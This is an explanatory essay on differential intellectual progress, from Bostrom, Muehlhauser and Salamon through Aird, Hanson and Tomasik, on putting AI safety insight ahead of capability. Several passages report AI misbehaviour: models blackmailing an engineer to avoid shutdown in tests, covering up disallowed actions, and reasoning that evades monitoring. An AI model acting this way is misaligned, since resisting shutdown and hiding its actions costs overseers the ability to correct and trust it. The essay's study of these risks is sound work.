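# Differential intellectual progress: putting wisdom and safety insight ahead of capability

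## Bostrom's principle and its extension from technologies to ideas

Differential intellectual progress is the proposal that people who fund, direct or carry out research should advance ideas that lower the risk of catastrophe faster than ideas that raise it. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon named the proposal in a 2012 chapter on the future of artificial intelligence. They extended to ideas a principle that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed in 2002 about the order in which technologies arrive. In 2013 the essayist Brian Tomasik broadened the proposal further, arguing that wisdom should grow faster than technology in general.

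Tomasik's main moral aim is to prevent suffering, but the principle that he and the others widened was originally about existential risks. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because lasting harm is central to this definition, it covers a future in which people survive but can never again develop very far, but not a horrible world war fought with conventional weapons, from which humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the overall probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent, and he traced most of the danger to technologies that nobody had yet built.

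One of those technologies is advanced AI, and the particular worry is an intelligence explosion. In this hypothetical feedback loop, AI systems become good enough at AI research to improve AI, the improved systems do the research even better, and machine ability soon far surpasses human ability. People might have little time to correct mistakes once the loop begins, so much could depend on what they understand beforehand.

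### Defences before weapons

Bostrom set out his principle in section 9.4 of the 2002 paper, beginning with the weakness of bans. If a technology promises large profits, someone will probably develop it. Bans are hard to enforce in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, especially when a technology needs neither rare materials nor large factories that an inspector could find. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal to humanity if the banned technology is a microscopic robot that copies itself in the wild.

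Bostrom thought people can affect the rate at which technologies develop and potentially their order. He added in passing that the extent of this power depends on how one defines "we". This is a large qualification, since a coalition of governments and a single laboratory have very different amounts of influence. The policy he called differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

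His main example in 2002 was molecular nanotechnology, the still hypothetical construction of machines atom by atom. Bostrom expected a destructive, self-copying nanobot to be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against it, which would leave a period of vulnerability. He therefore wanted a working defence to exist before many independent powers could attack, because a secret is very hard to contain once many parties share it. For biotechnology, he wanted more research into vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and he wanted biological weapons delayed as long as possible. He treated a development that helps attack and defence equally as neutral, unless a country "we identify as responsible" makes it, because it then adds to that country's lead over potential enemies.

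Applying the principle to biotechnology is harder than the list of vaccines and sensors suggests, as one of Bostrom's own examples shows. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally created a strain of mousepox with 100 percent mortality, and they published the work openly. A funder who sorted projects by purpose would have classified this one as pest control. The strain also killed half of the vaccinated mice, so having a vaccine first did not guarantee protection.

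Bostrom offered his principle as an alternative to slowing all technological development, according to *Differential progress*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. He gives the reason elsewhere in his paper. Under his definition, a permanent failure to develop technologically would itself be an existential disaster, and without technology humanity would have no chance of avoiding one. Since technology creates the largest risks and is also the only way past them, the remaining question is which technologies to pursue.

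Bostrom ended section 9.4 by naming peace, international cooperation and the traditions that help democracies prosper as developments outside technology that are beneficial in almost all scenarios. His original account of the principle therefore already included politics and culture alongside technologies such as vaccines. He qualified this in a footnote, writing that a million dollars could make a vast difference to the amount of research on existential risks, while the same sum spent on world peace would be "like a drop in the ocean".

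He also put superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the human, among the technologies worth having early. He argued that humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, whatever else it builds first. If superintelligence comes before nanotechnology, it can advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology, shortening the time between the first dangerous nanobots and an adequate defence. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Bostrom allowed one main exception, for people who want superintelligence to come from "uploading" (copying human minds into computers), which nanotechnology would make much easier. He recommended intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance for similar reasons, but conceded that dictators could also use surveillance.

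Yet the same paper lists badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might go extinct. In Bostrom's example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The case for getting superintelligence early is easy to reconcile with this example only if the danger is about the same whenever superintelligence arrives. If each extra year of study teaches people more about giving a machine the right goals, an earlier arrival is more dangerous, and the argument in section 9.4 doesn't account for that.

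### From technologies to ideas

In their 2012 chapter, *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon quoted Bostrom's recommendation and added that a good outcome from an intelligence explosion also appears to depend on solving certain problems in decision theory and value theory before anyone creates the first AI. Decision theory is the study of rational choice, and value theory is the study of what is good or worth wanting. Neither produces technology in the ordinary sense. A result in decision theory doesn't protect people directly, as a vaccine does; it helps only if the people who build the AI know it and use it.

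Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore recommended differential intellectual progress, defined as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". For AI, this means that scientific, philosophical and technical work on safety should outpace work on capability, which is what an AI system can do, whatever its aims. The hope is that people develop safe superhuman AI before superhuman AI of an arbitrary kind. Muehlhauser and Salamon gave their own arguments for expecting the arbitrary kind to be dangerous, but the definition does not depend on those arguments.

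Bostrom had treated superintelligence as a single item on a timeline, to be developed before or after nanotechnology. Besides adding philosophy, Muehlhauser and Salamon split superintelligence into capability and safety insight, meaning knowledge of how to make powerful AI act as its makers and others would want. The two can advance at different speeds, so someone who accepts their principle can want safety insight as early as possible and capability later, a preference that could not be expressed in the terms of Bostrom's 2002 argument.

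They also described Bostrom's principle as a special case of their own. That is right for inventing technologies, since inventing a vaccine is intellectual progress. It fits less well with what Bostrom wrote about using technologies. His definition refers to their "implementation", and his nanotechnology example depends on somebody having deployed the defence in time. A government that manufactures and distributes an existing vaccine changes the balance between defence and attack without having to discover anything.

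### Three nested notions

Michael Aird, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2020, observed that people often used these terms without defining them or explaining how they differ. He ordered them from narrowest to broadest. Differential technological development concerns lasting changes in technology. Differential intellectual progress includes it and covers lasting changes in ideas and knowledge. Differential progress is the broadest and covers lasting changes of any kind. Other writers had already used the term "differential progress", but Aird had not seen anyone say whether it meant something different from the other two. He defined it by removing the word "intellectual" from Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition and replacing "progress" with "developments", which gave "prioritizing risk-reducing developments over risk-increasing developments".

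The broadest notion, differential progress, includes changes that few people would call intellectual. Aird's tentative examples of developments that may reduce risk include the spread of democracy, pacifism, cosmopolitanism and emotional stability. His examples of those that may increase it include nationalism and egoism. Economic growth appears on both lists because its effect on risk is especially disputed. He used these examples to illustrate the concept and did not claim that any of them belongs where he put it. He also suggested that Tomasik's essay is about differential progress, although Tomasik used the narrower name.

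It sounds odd to call a rise in nationalism "progress", as one reader of the post objected. Aird agreed that the word is misleading. He meant it as a neutral label for a relatively lasting change, good or bad, and would have preferred "development" throughout if the older phrases had not already caught on. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) likewise avoided calling the growth of technological capability "progress", because such growth is not by definition an improvement. The principle needs the neutral meaning because if all progress were good, there would be no risk-increasing progress to hold back.

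Aird also distinguished differential progress from good actions in general. The principle ranks developments only by their effect on catastrophic and existential risks. Paying for bednets to prevent infant deaths may be an excellent thing to do because it protects the health of people now alive, but it has little to do with humanity's long-term survival. Conversely, a technology might carry an extremely slight risk and greatly improve the lives of the present population. Slowing it down would count as differential progress, since total risk would fall, but could still be the wrong thing to do. Showing that something is an instance of differential progress therefore gives one reason in its favour, which other reasons may outweigh.

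### Democracy as a test case

Democracy shows how firm the borders between the three notions are. Suppose that its spread lowers existential risk. Conceiving of democracy was clearly intellectual progress. Teaching people about it adds nothing to what humanity knows, but Aird counted teaching as intellectual progress too, partly because he read Tomasik as including education and the spread of existing ideas. On this view, humanity makes intellectual progress when more people understand something, even if nobody discovers anything new.

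Getting a country to adopt democracy is harder to classify. People in some places may know all about democracy but not have it. Adopting it will also take some new thinking, for instance about how to draw constituencies or whether a president or a parliament should head the government. Aird regarded such work as an edge case that could be classed as either intellectual or non-intellectual progress. He thought the clear cases of non-intellectual progress are changes in people's attitudes and loyalties, and carrying out a plan whose details everybody already knows.

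A commenter objected to Aird that whenever anyone changes the world, somebody learns something relevant along the way, so every instance of differential progress seems to be an instance of differential intellectual progress as well. Aird answered that a change counts as intellectual only if the outcome could not have come about without someone's gain in knowledge. If a teacher explains democracy to a student, who supports it as a result, the new knowledge produced the support. If a speaker stirs a crowd or makes democracy look attractive, the listeners may also learn that the speaker is good, but their emotions produced the support and that knowledge is a by-product. If a listener instead backed democracy after reasoning that doing so would win the approval of friends, knowledge would again be a necessary step.

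The test is a real answer to the commenter, but it is hard to apply. Nobody can say with much confidence which of a voter's convictions came from reasons and which from a good speech, and a campaign that brings democracy to a whole country will work in both ways. The test also means that the three notions may not nest neatly. Aird suggested extending it to technology, so that a change counts as technological when a change in technology was a necessary step. By that standard, distributing an existing vaccine could be technological progress without being intellectual progress. These labels matter little to someone deciding what to fund, because they don't help settle whether democracy lowers the risk.

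### Technology in the broad sense

This sorting assumes that "technology" has roughly its everyday meaning, and Aird took Bostrom to use the word that way. The 2002 paper supports this reading, because it lists peace among developments outside technology. Bostrom later used the word far more broadly. The EA Forum entry cites two works as evidence, including a short 2009 chapter for a companion to the philosophy of technology, in which Bostrom counted as technology "not only gadgets but also methods, techniques and institution design principles". The entry does not cite his longer chapter of the same year and title, which defines technology even more broadly, as all the useful information that a culture can pass on. This includes language, double-entry bookkeeping and Robert's Rules of Order, a manual for running meetings.

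The other work, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks whether some possible invention would by default destroy the civilization that made it. It counts scientific ideas, institutional designs, ideologies, concepts and memes as possible inventions of this kind. If technology is defined this broadly, the EA Forum entry concludes, differential technological development becomes roughly equivalent to differential progress, and the smallest of Aird's three circles grows to about the size of the largest.

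That conclusion rests almost entirely on the 2019 paper. The short 2009 chapter gives the wide definition in a passage about economic growth and never mentions the principle. In 2019 Bostrom restated the principle a few pages after widening the word, and he also extended it from existential risks to lesser disasters, such as the death of 15 percent of the world's population. As a way to pursue differential technological development, he proposed strengthening the biological weapons convention and maintaining the global taboo on such weapons. This example shows how much the meaning had changed, since neither a treaty nor a taboo is a technology in the ordinary sense, and in 2002 he would presumably have listed them with peace and cooperation.

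Even so, the two notions are not quite the same. Bostrom's 2019 paper discusses changing people's motives under a separate heading from steering technology. If a population became more peaceful without any new institution, doctrine or technique, that would be differential progress in Aird's sense, but Bostrom probably would not have called the change technological. It is hard to be sure, because he counted ideologies and memes as technology, and motives often change when an ideology spreads.

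## Muehlhauser and Salamon's case for putting safety insight first

Muehlhauser and Salamon argued for their proposal in sections 4.1 and 4.2 of the 2012 chapter. The argument has five premises:

1. A superhuman AI would pursue whatever goals it has, and more intelligence would not improve those goals.
2. Most of the goals it could have would lead it to destroy things that people value.
3. Giving it good goals requires theory that nobody has yet worked out.
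4. If the first superhuman AI has bad goals, people may not get a second chance.
5. Boxes, tripwires and other outside constraints would at best buy time.

They concluded that people must develop safe superhuman AI before anyone develops superhuman AI with arbitrary goals.

The argument depends most on the premise about second chances. Without it, the argument shows that superhuman AI is dangerous and that people don't yet know how to make it safe, but not that they must learn this before building it. Engineers learned much about aircraft safety by investigating crashes. If they could learn about superhuman AI in the same way, safety insight and capability could advance together.

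This premise met an early objection on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. Muehlhauser had invited comments on the chapter in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*, and one reader complained about a sentence implying that humanity would get only one attempt. The reader wrote that people had already failed to build AI safely "a million times" and that only a failure nobody could recover from would be final. The reply was "Good catch, thanks." So the premise has to be about systems powerful enough that people cannot stop them or repair the damage.

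Failures so far have left room for another try. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that AI systems, including the AI company Anthropic's Claude models, had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic's researchers investigated afterwards. It's unclear how far lessons from such investigations will apply to a system that nobody can stop. People will have had a lot of practice if that system behaves much like its predecessors, but the practice may give them false confidence if it behaves well only while they can still correct it.

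The claim that an AI would keep its goals also needs defending, since a machine able to rewrite itself might be expected to outgrow the goals its makers gave it. The usual defence is a thought experiment in which Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because, by his present values, the result would be terrible. An AI that judges changes to itself by its present goals would protect those goals for the same reason. This argument works for an agent with definite goals and control over how it changes. It applies less well to a system whose behaviour varies from one situation to the next, because it is then hard to say which goals the system would protect.

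Two considerations support the premise that most goals are destructive. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued that rational systems with very different aims would all have reason to protect themselves and acquire resources, since both help with almost any aim. Human values are also complicated, so an AI is unlikely to share them unless its makers work hard to ensure it does. This second consideration depends on an AI's goals being drawn from an enormous range of possibilities. Language models learn from human writing, which narrows the range, and by 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 seemed to understand human values fairly well. The premise is therefore weaker than it was in 2012, but it isn't refuted, because a system can understand human values without acting on them.

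As for outside constraints, the philosopher David Chalmers had pointed out that a perfectly sealed AI would be impossible or pointless, because people must at least observe a machine to use it, and whatever they observe can influence them. Even a good box holds only one machine, and other teams may build machines with weaker safeguards. Still, if the theory is unfinished, a box that held for a few years might give researchers time to study a dangerous system and correct it. They would then have the second chance that Muehlhauser and Salamon warn may not exist.

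### The problems in decision theory and value theory

The chapter cited Muehlhauser's 2011 list of unsolved theoretical problems. He called the list very preliminary and said he had probably stated every problem poorly, since finding a precise statement was part of the work. He took encouragement from people such as Claude Shannon, who had made the vague idea of information mathematically precise.

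One item on the list, the five-and-ten problem, concerns an agent that wants as much money as possible and must choose between $5 and $10. The agent supposes that it takes the $5. It knows that it always takes the larger sum, so the $5 must then be worth more than the $10, and it concludes that it should take the $5. This reasoning is plainly wrong, but a version of it still works in formal logic.

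A is the amount the agent takes, and U is the amount it ends up with. The agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", then takes the sum that the statement pairs with the larger value of U. P is the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of P before it finds any other proof of this form. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the $5.
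2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent took $5 and has $5. The second half is true as well, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent did not take $10.
3. So if the agent proves P, P is true. The agent can work this out by examining its own program.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that a formal system able to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
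5. The agent can therefore prove P. If it comes to this proof first, it takes the $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true, but "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true only because the agent never takes the $10. Its mistake is to treat that statement as information about what would happen if it did. A better decision theory would have to specify what would happen if an agent did something it can prove it won't do, and more computing power doesn't provide that.

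Löb's theorem also creates a problem for an AI that tries to improve itself. Before handing control to a new version, a careful AI might want a proof that everything the new version proves is true. If the new version reasons by the same rules, this would also prove that the AI's own proofs are trustworthy. But by Löb's theorem, a system that could prove this about every statement could prove every statement, including false ones. An AI that insisted on such a proof could therefore not accept a successor that reasoned as well as it does. Since an intelligence explosion is a long series of successors, Muehlhauser listed the need for a decision theory that can handle changes to itself.

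Goals can also lose their meaning when an AI learns more. A utility function assigns each state of the world a number for how good it is, so it needs a vocabulary for describing those states. Suppose an AI's makers write its goals in terms of solid objects with definite positions, and the AI later adopts a physics that contains only fields. The old function assigns no number to states described in terms of fields. The AI needs to translate the new descriptions into old ones, but several translations may fit the evidence equally well and lead to different actions. The original function doesn't determine which is right. Peter de Blanc had suggested possible solutions in 2011, which Muehlhauser thought needed further development.

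Deciding what the goals should be is a problem for value theory. People do not have utility functions that a programmer could copy, because their choices are inconsistent. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would need a function in which A scores higher than itself. One response is to extrapolate what people would want if they had thought long enough to settle the conflicts among their preferences. Muehlhauser wrote that no plausible algorithm for this existed, and that philosophers had mainly shown that certain methods fail. It was also unclear whose values to extrapolate, and whether leaving out other animals would be unjust. These choices matter less if different starting values converge after enough reflection, but he thought it far from clear that they do.

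The list closed with questions of strategy. Copying human brains into computers might produce minds able to solve the remaining problems, or it might first give somebody the knowledge to build dangerous brain-like AI. Researchers also had to decide which results were safe to publish and how to avoid an arms race between governments. Muehlhauser asked whether to spend the next ten years on the research, or to use the first seven to raise money and teach people to reason better, and then recruit a stronger team.

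Much of this theory assumes an AI with an explicit utility function that people can read. Muehlhauser's reason was that the actions of any other kind of AI would be hard to predict. The premise about unsolved theory therefore depends on the AI's design. A neural network that acquires its behaviour in training doesn't search for proofs about its own choices, so the five-and-ten problem doesn't arise for it in this form, although the question of whose values it should have still does.

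### Hanson's objection

The anthology that contained the chapter also printed a reply by the economist Robin Hanson, which a LessWrong user later posted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*. Hanson argued that the danger is old. Human power has grown at an increasing rate throughout history, and values have changed faster whenever power grew faster. Lifespans have not shrunk, so people now live alongside younger generations who are more powerful than they are and whose values they may dislike. To illustrate this, he quoted the chapter's warning about machines superior to people in science, manufacturing and strategy, but replaced the words for machines with "descendants". He thought it mattered little whether those descendants were machines or biological.

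Hanson's second argument concerned the remedy. He coined the term "value totalitarians" for central powers that would give up growth and control everything related to values to prevent unwanted changes in them. The plan would work only if AI with a transparent design came early and was efficient, and if either every team agreed to use good values or the first successful team used them and stopped all the others. Hanson doubted that this was feasible and distrusted the concentration of power needed even to attempt it. He wrote that parents teach their children values, but that people are revolted by brainwashing so extreme that a child can no longer question what it learned. Still, he conceded that the option deserved consideration.

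The reposter, who shared the reply without endorsing it, answered it on Muehlhauser and Salamon's behalf. The reposter argued that calling a nuclear weapon design or a computer virus a "descendant" would be no reason to treat it like a child, so anyone who claims that AI resembles a child in the ways that matter has to argue for it. The charge of brainwashing also applies whether the method produces friendly or unfriendly AI, because choosing either one determines what the machine will value and prevents the other machine from existing. The unfriendly method is probably much easier, but the reposter saw no moral difference in that.

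Commenters on the repost added that human generations have disagreed about gods and enemies, but the young have not typically had both the power and the desire to exterminate their elders. This makes the dispute a factual one, rather than a philosophical one, about how much AI values will differ from human values. Hanson's historical trends give a reason to expect a difference but don't show its size, and the 2012 argument depends on its being very large.

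His worry about power is harder to dismiss, and the attached answer doesn't address it. Even if the first superhuman AI is safe, people remain in danger from the second and third unless the teams building them also have the necessary knowledge and use it, or somebody stops them. Supporters of the plan have to say who would stop those teams and what would restrain whoever had that power.

### Whether safety insight can advance by itself

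The plan also assumes that people can advance safety insight without advancing capability just as much. The basic case for favouring safety insight is that building safe superhuman AI requires both safety insight and capability, while building unsafe superhuman AI requires only capability. Faster computers, better algorithms, larger datasets and discoveries about the brain help with both kinds, but without matching work on safety they make the unsafe kind possible first.

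Some protective work adds little to capability. An AI might gain power quickly by taking over badly protected computers, so better computer security reduces the danger without making any AI more intelligent. A sound method of extrapolating human values would also improve safety without adding much capability. Solutions to other problems on the 2011 list could make AI more capable. Muehlhauser wanted practical approximations to ideal probabilistic reasoning and better ways for an AI to form beliefs from evidence, so that a friendly AI would have an accurate picture of the world. An AI with terrible goals could use the same methods to pursue those goals more effectively.

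In 2011, Muehlhauser acknowledged that most of the work he listed under safe architectures would, if completed, bring both friendly and unfriendly AI closer, and would especially help the unfriendly kind. He thought it had to be done anyway, because without it people could build only unfriendly AI.

Whether that reasoning holds for a project depends on how much the project speeds up safety and capability. If it brings the necessary safety insight forward by s years and superhuman capability forward by c years, safety's lead over capability changes by s − c years. A project that saves three years on safety and one on capability adds two years to the lead, while one that saves a year on safety and two on capability shortens it by a year, even if it is called safety work. Nobody can measure s or c accurately in advance, and researchers who enjoy a problem are tempted to overestimate s.

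One reader of Muehlhauser's draft hoped that markets would bring about much of the needed safety, because people (except perhaps the military) won't buy unsafe machines. To the extent that this is true, companies will pay for safety without being asked. But a more reliable product also sells better, and the income can pay for more work on capability. The same reader noted that car buyers accept some deaths in exchange for speed, so customers may settle for less safety than Muehlhauser and Salamon's plan requires. A group that held back its own capability work could also let others who cared less about safety take the lead.

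### How the plan has fared

Muehlhauser's list now carries a notice that it is very out of date, and much research on alignment, which aims to make AI act as people intend, has become experimental. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues described such a change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, had moved from an ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer them towards practical problems on which experiments can show whether they are making progress. A year later, Lindsey reported a similar move at Anthropic, where the interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

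That timetable is very different from the one in the 2012 chapter, which called for settling the theory before the first superhuman AI existed. Experimental work also needs capable models to test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic first ran a live alignment assessment during training on its Claude 4 models. Among other problems, the assessment found that models in fictional ethical dilemmas sometimes took badly misaligned actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nobody could have run that test in 2012, so some safety insight is possible only after the capability it concerns exists, and a strict policy of safety first would have delayed it.

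The improvement on that test has been large. Anthropic's own account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and zero for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. When Kutasov and colleagues trained older models directly on cases like the test, the models did better on the test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite unlike being threatened with shutdown. This is some evidence that a model can learn good conduct in one setting and apply it in another without anyone writing down a utility function.

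Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tried a related method. Between a model's general training and its alignment training, they trained it on synthetic documents about its Model Spec, which describes how the model should behave. This substantially reduced misbehaviour such as blackmail. They also found that two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which spec the earlier documents described. So examples of good behaviour do not by themselves determine what a model learns to value. Specifying goals is still difficult with these newer methods, although researchers can now study the problem by experiment.

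Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training can also spread bad behaviour further than intended. Models that learn to write insecure code may go on to deceive people or give harmful advice on unrelated subjects.

Gains in capability are weakening one of the main tools for overseeing AI, which is reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team is trying to compensate with methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. In this area, at least, capability has advanced first and safety researchers are working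 to restore oversight they previously had, which is the reverse of the order Muehlhauser and Salamon recommended.

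## Tomasik's case for wisdom before technology

Muehlhauser and Salamon were mostly advising people who work on AI. Brian Tomasik applied their principle to everyone else, including students choosing a degree and governments deciding how much engineering to fund. His essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk is *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013, last revised December 2015). According to the EA Forum's entry *Brian Tomasik*, he co-founded the center, a research group, under another name in 2013 and still advises it.

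Tomasik quoted the definition of differential intellectual progress and said he would personally replace "risk" with "suffering". This changes which futures count as bad. Someone who wants to reduce suffering may fear human survival more than extinction if the survivors colonize space and multiply the number of beings who can suffer. Most of Tomasik's essay doesn't depend on this difference, because he was looking for changes that people with almost any values could welcome.

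Tomasik also compared whole fields, whereas Muehlhauser and Salamon had compared lines of AI research. As a rule of thumb, he thought that speeding up technology may do more harm than good, while speeding up social science is probably beneficial on balance. He thought the humanities and pure natural sciences can also help, but probably less for the same effort. He expected AI to control the long-run future unless a catastrophe came first, so he thought every other field ultimately matters through its influence on AI. He counted tolerance and political institutions as part of wisdom, along with knowledge, which fits Aird's view that the essay is really about differential progress.

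The ranking describes averages, and Tomasik stressed that it has many exceptions. The Internet, for example, is a technology that helped spread wisdom by making Wikipedia possible. He meant the ranking for broad decisions, such as whether to support more funding for engineering programmes. For someone choosing a career, the particular job matters more, because its effects may be very different from the average for its field.

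### Why a race costs everyone

Tomasik called greater reflection positive-sum because he thought it improves the prospects of all value systems. His main reason was that a team racing to build AI will build whatever can win, even if the result is much worse than what the team itself wanted, and will ignore what other teams want. Suffering reducers also lose, since a hurried team is less likely to guard against "suffering subroutines", parts of a program that might suffer. With more time, the teams could build something better by their own standards and bargain over what it should do.

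In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Tomasik illustrated the bargain with two movements racing to control the first general AI. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each side's expected value from racing is 50.

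The two sides could instead agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't need, and keeping some of every species. Tomasik guessed that this might be about 60 percent as good as total victory for the ecologists. Each side would then get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50. Both gain because they care most about different things. If their values were exact opposites, no compromise could make both better off.

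Some agents would still prefer the race. Tomasik imagined one that values a happy brain by the square of its size. If M is all the matter available, an even chance of getting everything is worth M²/2 to this agent, while a guaranteed half is worth only (M/2)², or M²/4. He thought such agents were rare. He also accepted that a bargain reflects each side's power, because each will insist on roughly what it could expect from fighting. A small movement like his own would therefore get a small share and would need a way to hold the others to the deal. He conceded that enforcement is much harder in AI development than in a society with courts and contracts.

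War makes all this less likely. In a companion essay, *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), Tomasik pointed out that conflict had driven the development of nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project employed more than 130,000 people during the Second World War, and the harsh terms that followed Pakistan's defeat in 1971 spurred its weapons programme. He thought a race for AI could make the future worse than a cautious path by "maybe 10%, 50%, 100%, or even 1000%", a range too wide to show much more than his confidence that a race would be worse.

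### What Tomasik would promote

Tomasik admitted that many of his proposals are clichés of graduation speeches. He favoured liberal-arts education because the humanities and social sciences contain much thought about human values and cooperation. He also didn't want students to neglect the hard sciences, because they teach clear thinking and because nobody can steer technology without understanding it.

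Tomasik also wanted more people to encounter unfamiliar worldviews, through forums such as TED talks. The drawback of popular science is that it draws people into research and may speed up discovery. He guessed that the net effect is good for subjects like mathematics and ecology, but was less sure about computer science, neuroscience and AI.

It is less obvious that spreading tolerance benefits everyone, because it changes what people want as well as what they know. A committed nationalist might see a more cosmopolitan public as a defeat. In his essay on compromise, Tomasik argued that persuasion is positive-sum when the listeners welcome it. An opponent of the death penalty who wins people over with evidence and argument benefits them if they wanted better-informed views, whereas smears and ominous music only shift support from one side to the other. But he accepted that some people do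 not want to be persuaded by any method, and that changing their minds harms them by their present values. Spreading tolerance is therefore positive-sum only among people who are open to persuasion.

Tomasik also recommended effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. He thought it would help answer questions that matter to many different groups.

He was less sure about a set of ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, and put two question marks after the heading. Shulman had suggested forecasting tournaments, prediction markets (in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts) and "science courts" for disputed technical questions. If major institutions were better at judging new developments, they would be less likely to respond foolishly to AI. Tomasik worried that the same tools would indirectly speed up technology, and that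 armies might use them in an arms race. He also doubted that they would encourage compassion as philosophical reflection might, since accurate forecasts are useful to people with any aims, including bad ones.

Tomasik guessed that none of this does as much good per dollar as direct work on AI, such as that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Muehlhauser worked. He doubted that the gap was vast, because everything in society affects everything else and more thoughtful people are better at finding the most important problems. He gave no figures, and the same interconnection spreads harms as well as benefits. His more modest aim was to help people judge the side effects of things they do anyway. For example, if a cousin were choosing between electrical engineering and physics with philosophy, Tomasik would favour the latter slightly more than he otherwise would.

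### Education, enhancement and one-sided caution

Tomasik wanted to favour cross-disciplinary and philosophical education rather than education in general, which trains engineers as well as philosophers.

Enhancing human intelligence raises the same difficulty. Tomasik left the question open and referred readers to Bostrom and to Muehlhauser's sketched list of considerations. One possibility on the list is that safe AI requires people far cleverer than anyone alive, while ordinary researchers could build unsafe AI by trial and error. In that case enhancement would have to come first. Cleverer people might also see the dangers sooner. But a powerful enhancement would probably spread widely and accelerate science in general, including work on capability. Safety researchers could gain an advantage by keeping the enhancement to themselves, but Muehlhauser thought that would be very hard unless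 it had some drawback, such as a 10 percent chance of cancer, that only the most devoted would accept.

Muehlhauser considered the general acceleration the most important factor and leaned against it. He thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could solve the safety problem in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right questions and were not in a race. If they failed, he expected it to be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not confident that either improves with IQ above about 140. If he was right, enhancement mostly increases the ability to make discoveries, which Tomasik thought was already growing too fast relative to wisdom.

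Tomasik warned that even pure reflection can backfire if only some people do it, because the careful become less likely to win against those who keep pursuing fast breakthroughs. He considered a case in which the United States slows its technological growth and China does not. He thought it could be slightly worse for China to control the future, because it was more authoritarian and cared less about animal welfare. But he judged this very small compared with the danger of faster technology for the whole planet. He reasoned that most non-military technology crosses borders, that China might reach American levels of humane concern within a few decades, and that American restraint in military technology would probably reduce the pressure on other countries.

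These replies are weakest for AI. In his companion essay, Tomasik expected governments to build general AI or at least control it, because no army would ignore such a threat. The point about non-military technology may therefore not apply. American restraint calms other countries only if they are responding to an American lead, and in a later list of his beliefs, Tomasik gave only even odds that the United States would be first if a government built human-level AI. A few decades of moral progress help only if AI takes that long to arrive. His general conclusion, that all parties in all countries must recognize the need to reflect, is sounder than his reassurance about this case, but much more demanding.

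### Faster chips and conscious machines

Tomasik thought that speeding up progress in computer hardware was probably bad, for reasons he took mainly from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Faster chips may bring AI sooner and leave less time for cooperation. They also lower the cost of building AI, so more groups, including extreme ones, can join the race. Hardware can also accumulate before anyone knows how to use it fully, and a breakthrough in software would then cause a sudden jump in ability. Bostrom added that cheap computing favours brute-force methods that people find hard to understand. Tomasik partly disagreed, since a copied human brain is also a brute-force design and might be easier to control than a more mathematical AI.

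He also opposed work on artificial consciousness because it helps advance AI in general and because he wanted society to become more humane before anyone could create conscious programs. He imagined companies using enemies that really feel as a selling point for violent video games.

The programmer Steve Grand defended his attempts to build very simple conscious creatures by saying they would make people ask hard questions about what it means to be alive. Tomasik thought this resembled what Bostrom calls second-guessing, the argument that people should develop a dangerous technology early, while it is still weak, so that others take its risks seriously. Tomasik and Bostrom were both sceptical of this kind of reasoning, because someone could defend any pace of development by claiming either that slowing down gives people time to think or that speeding up usefully frightens them.

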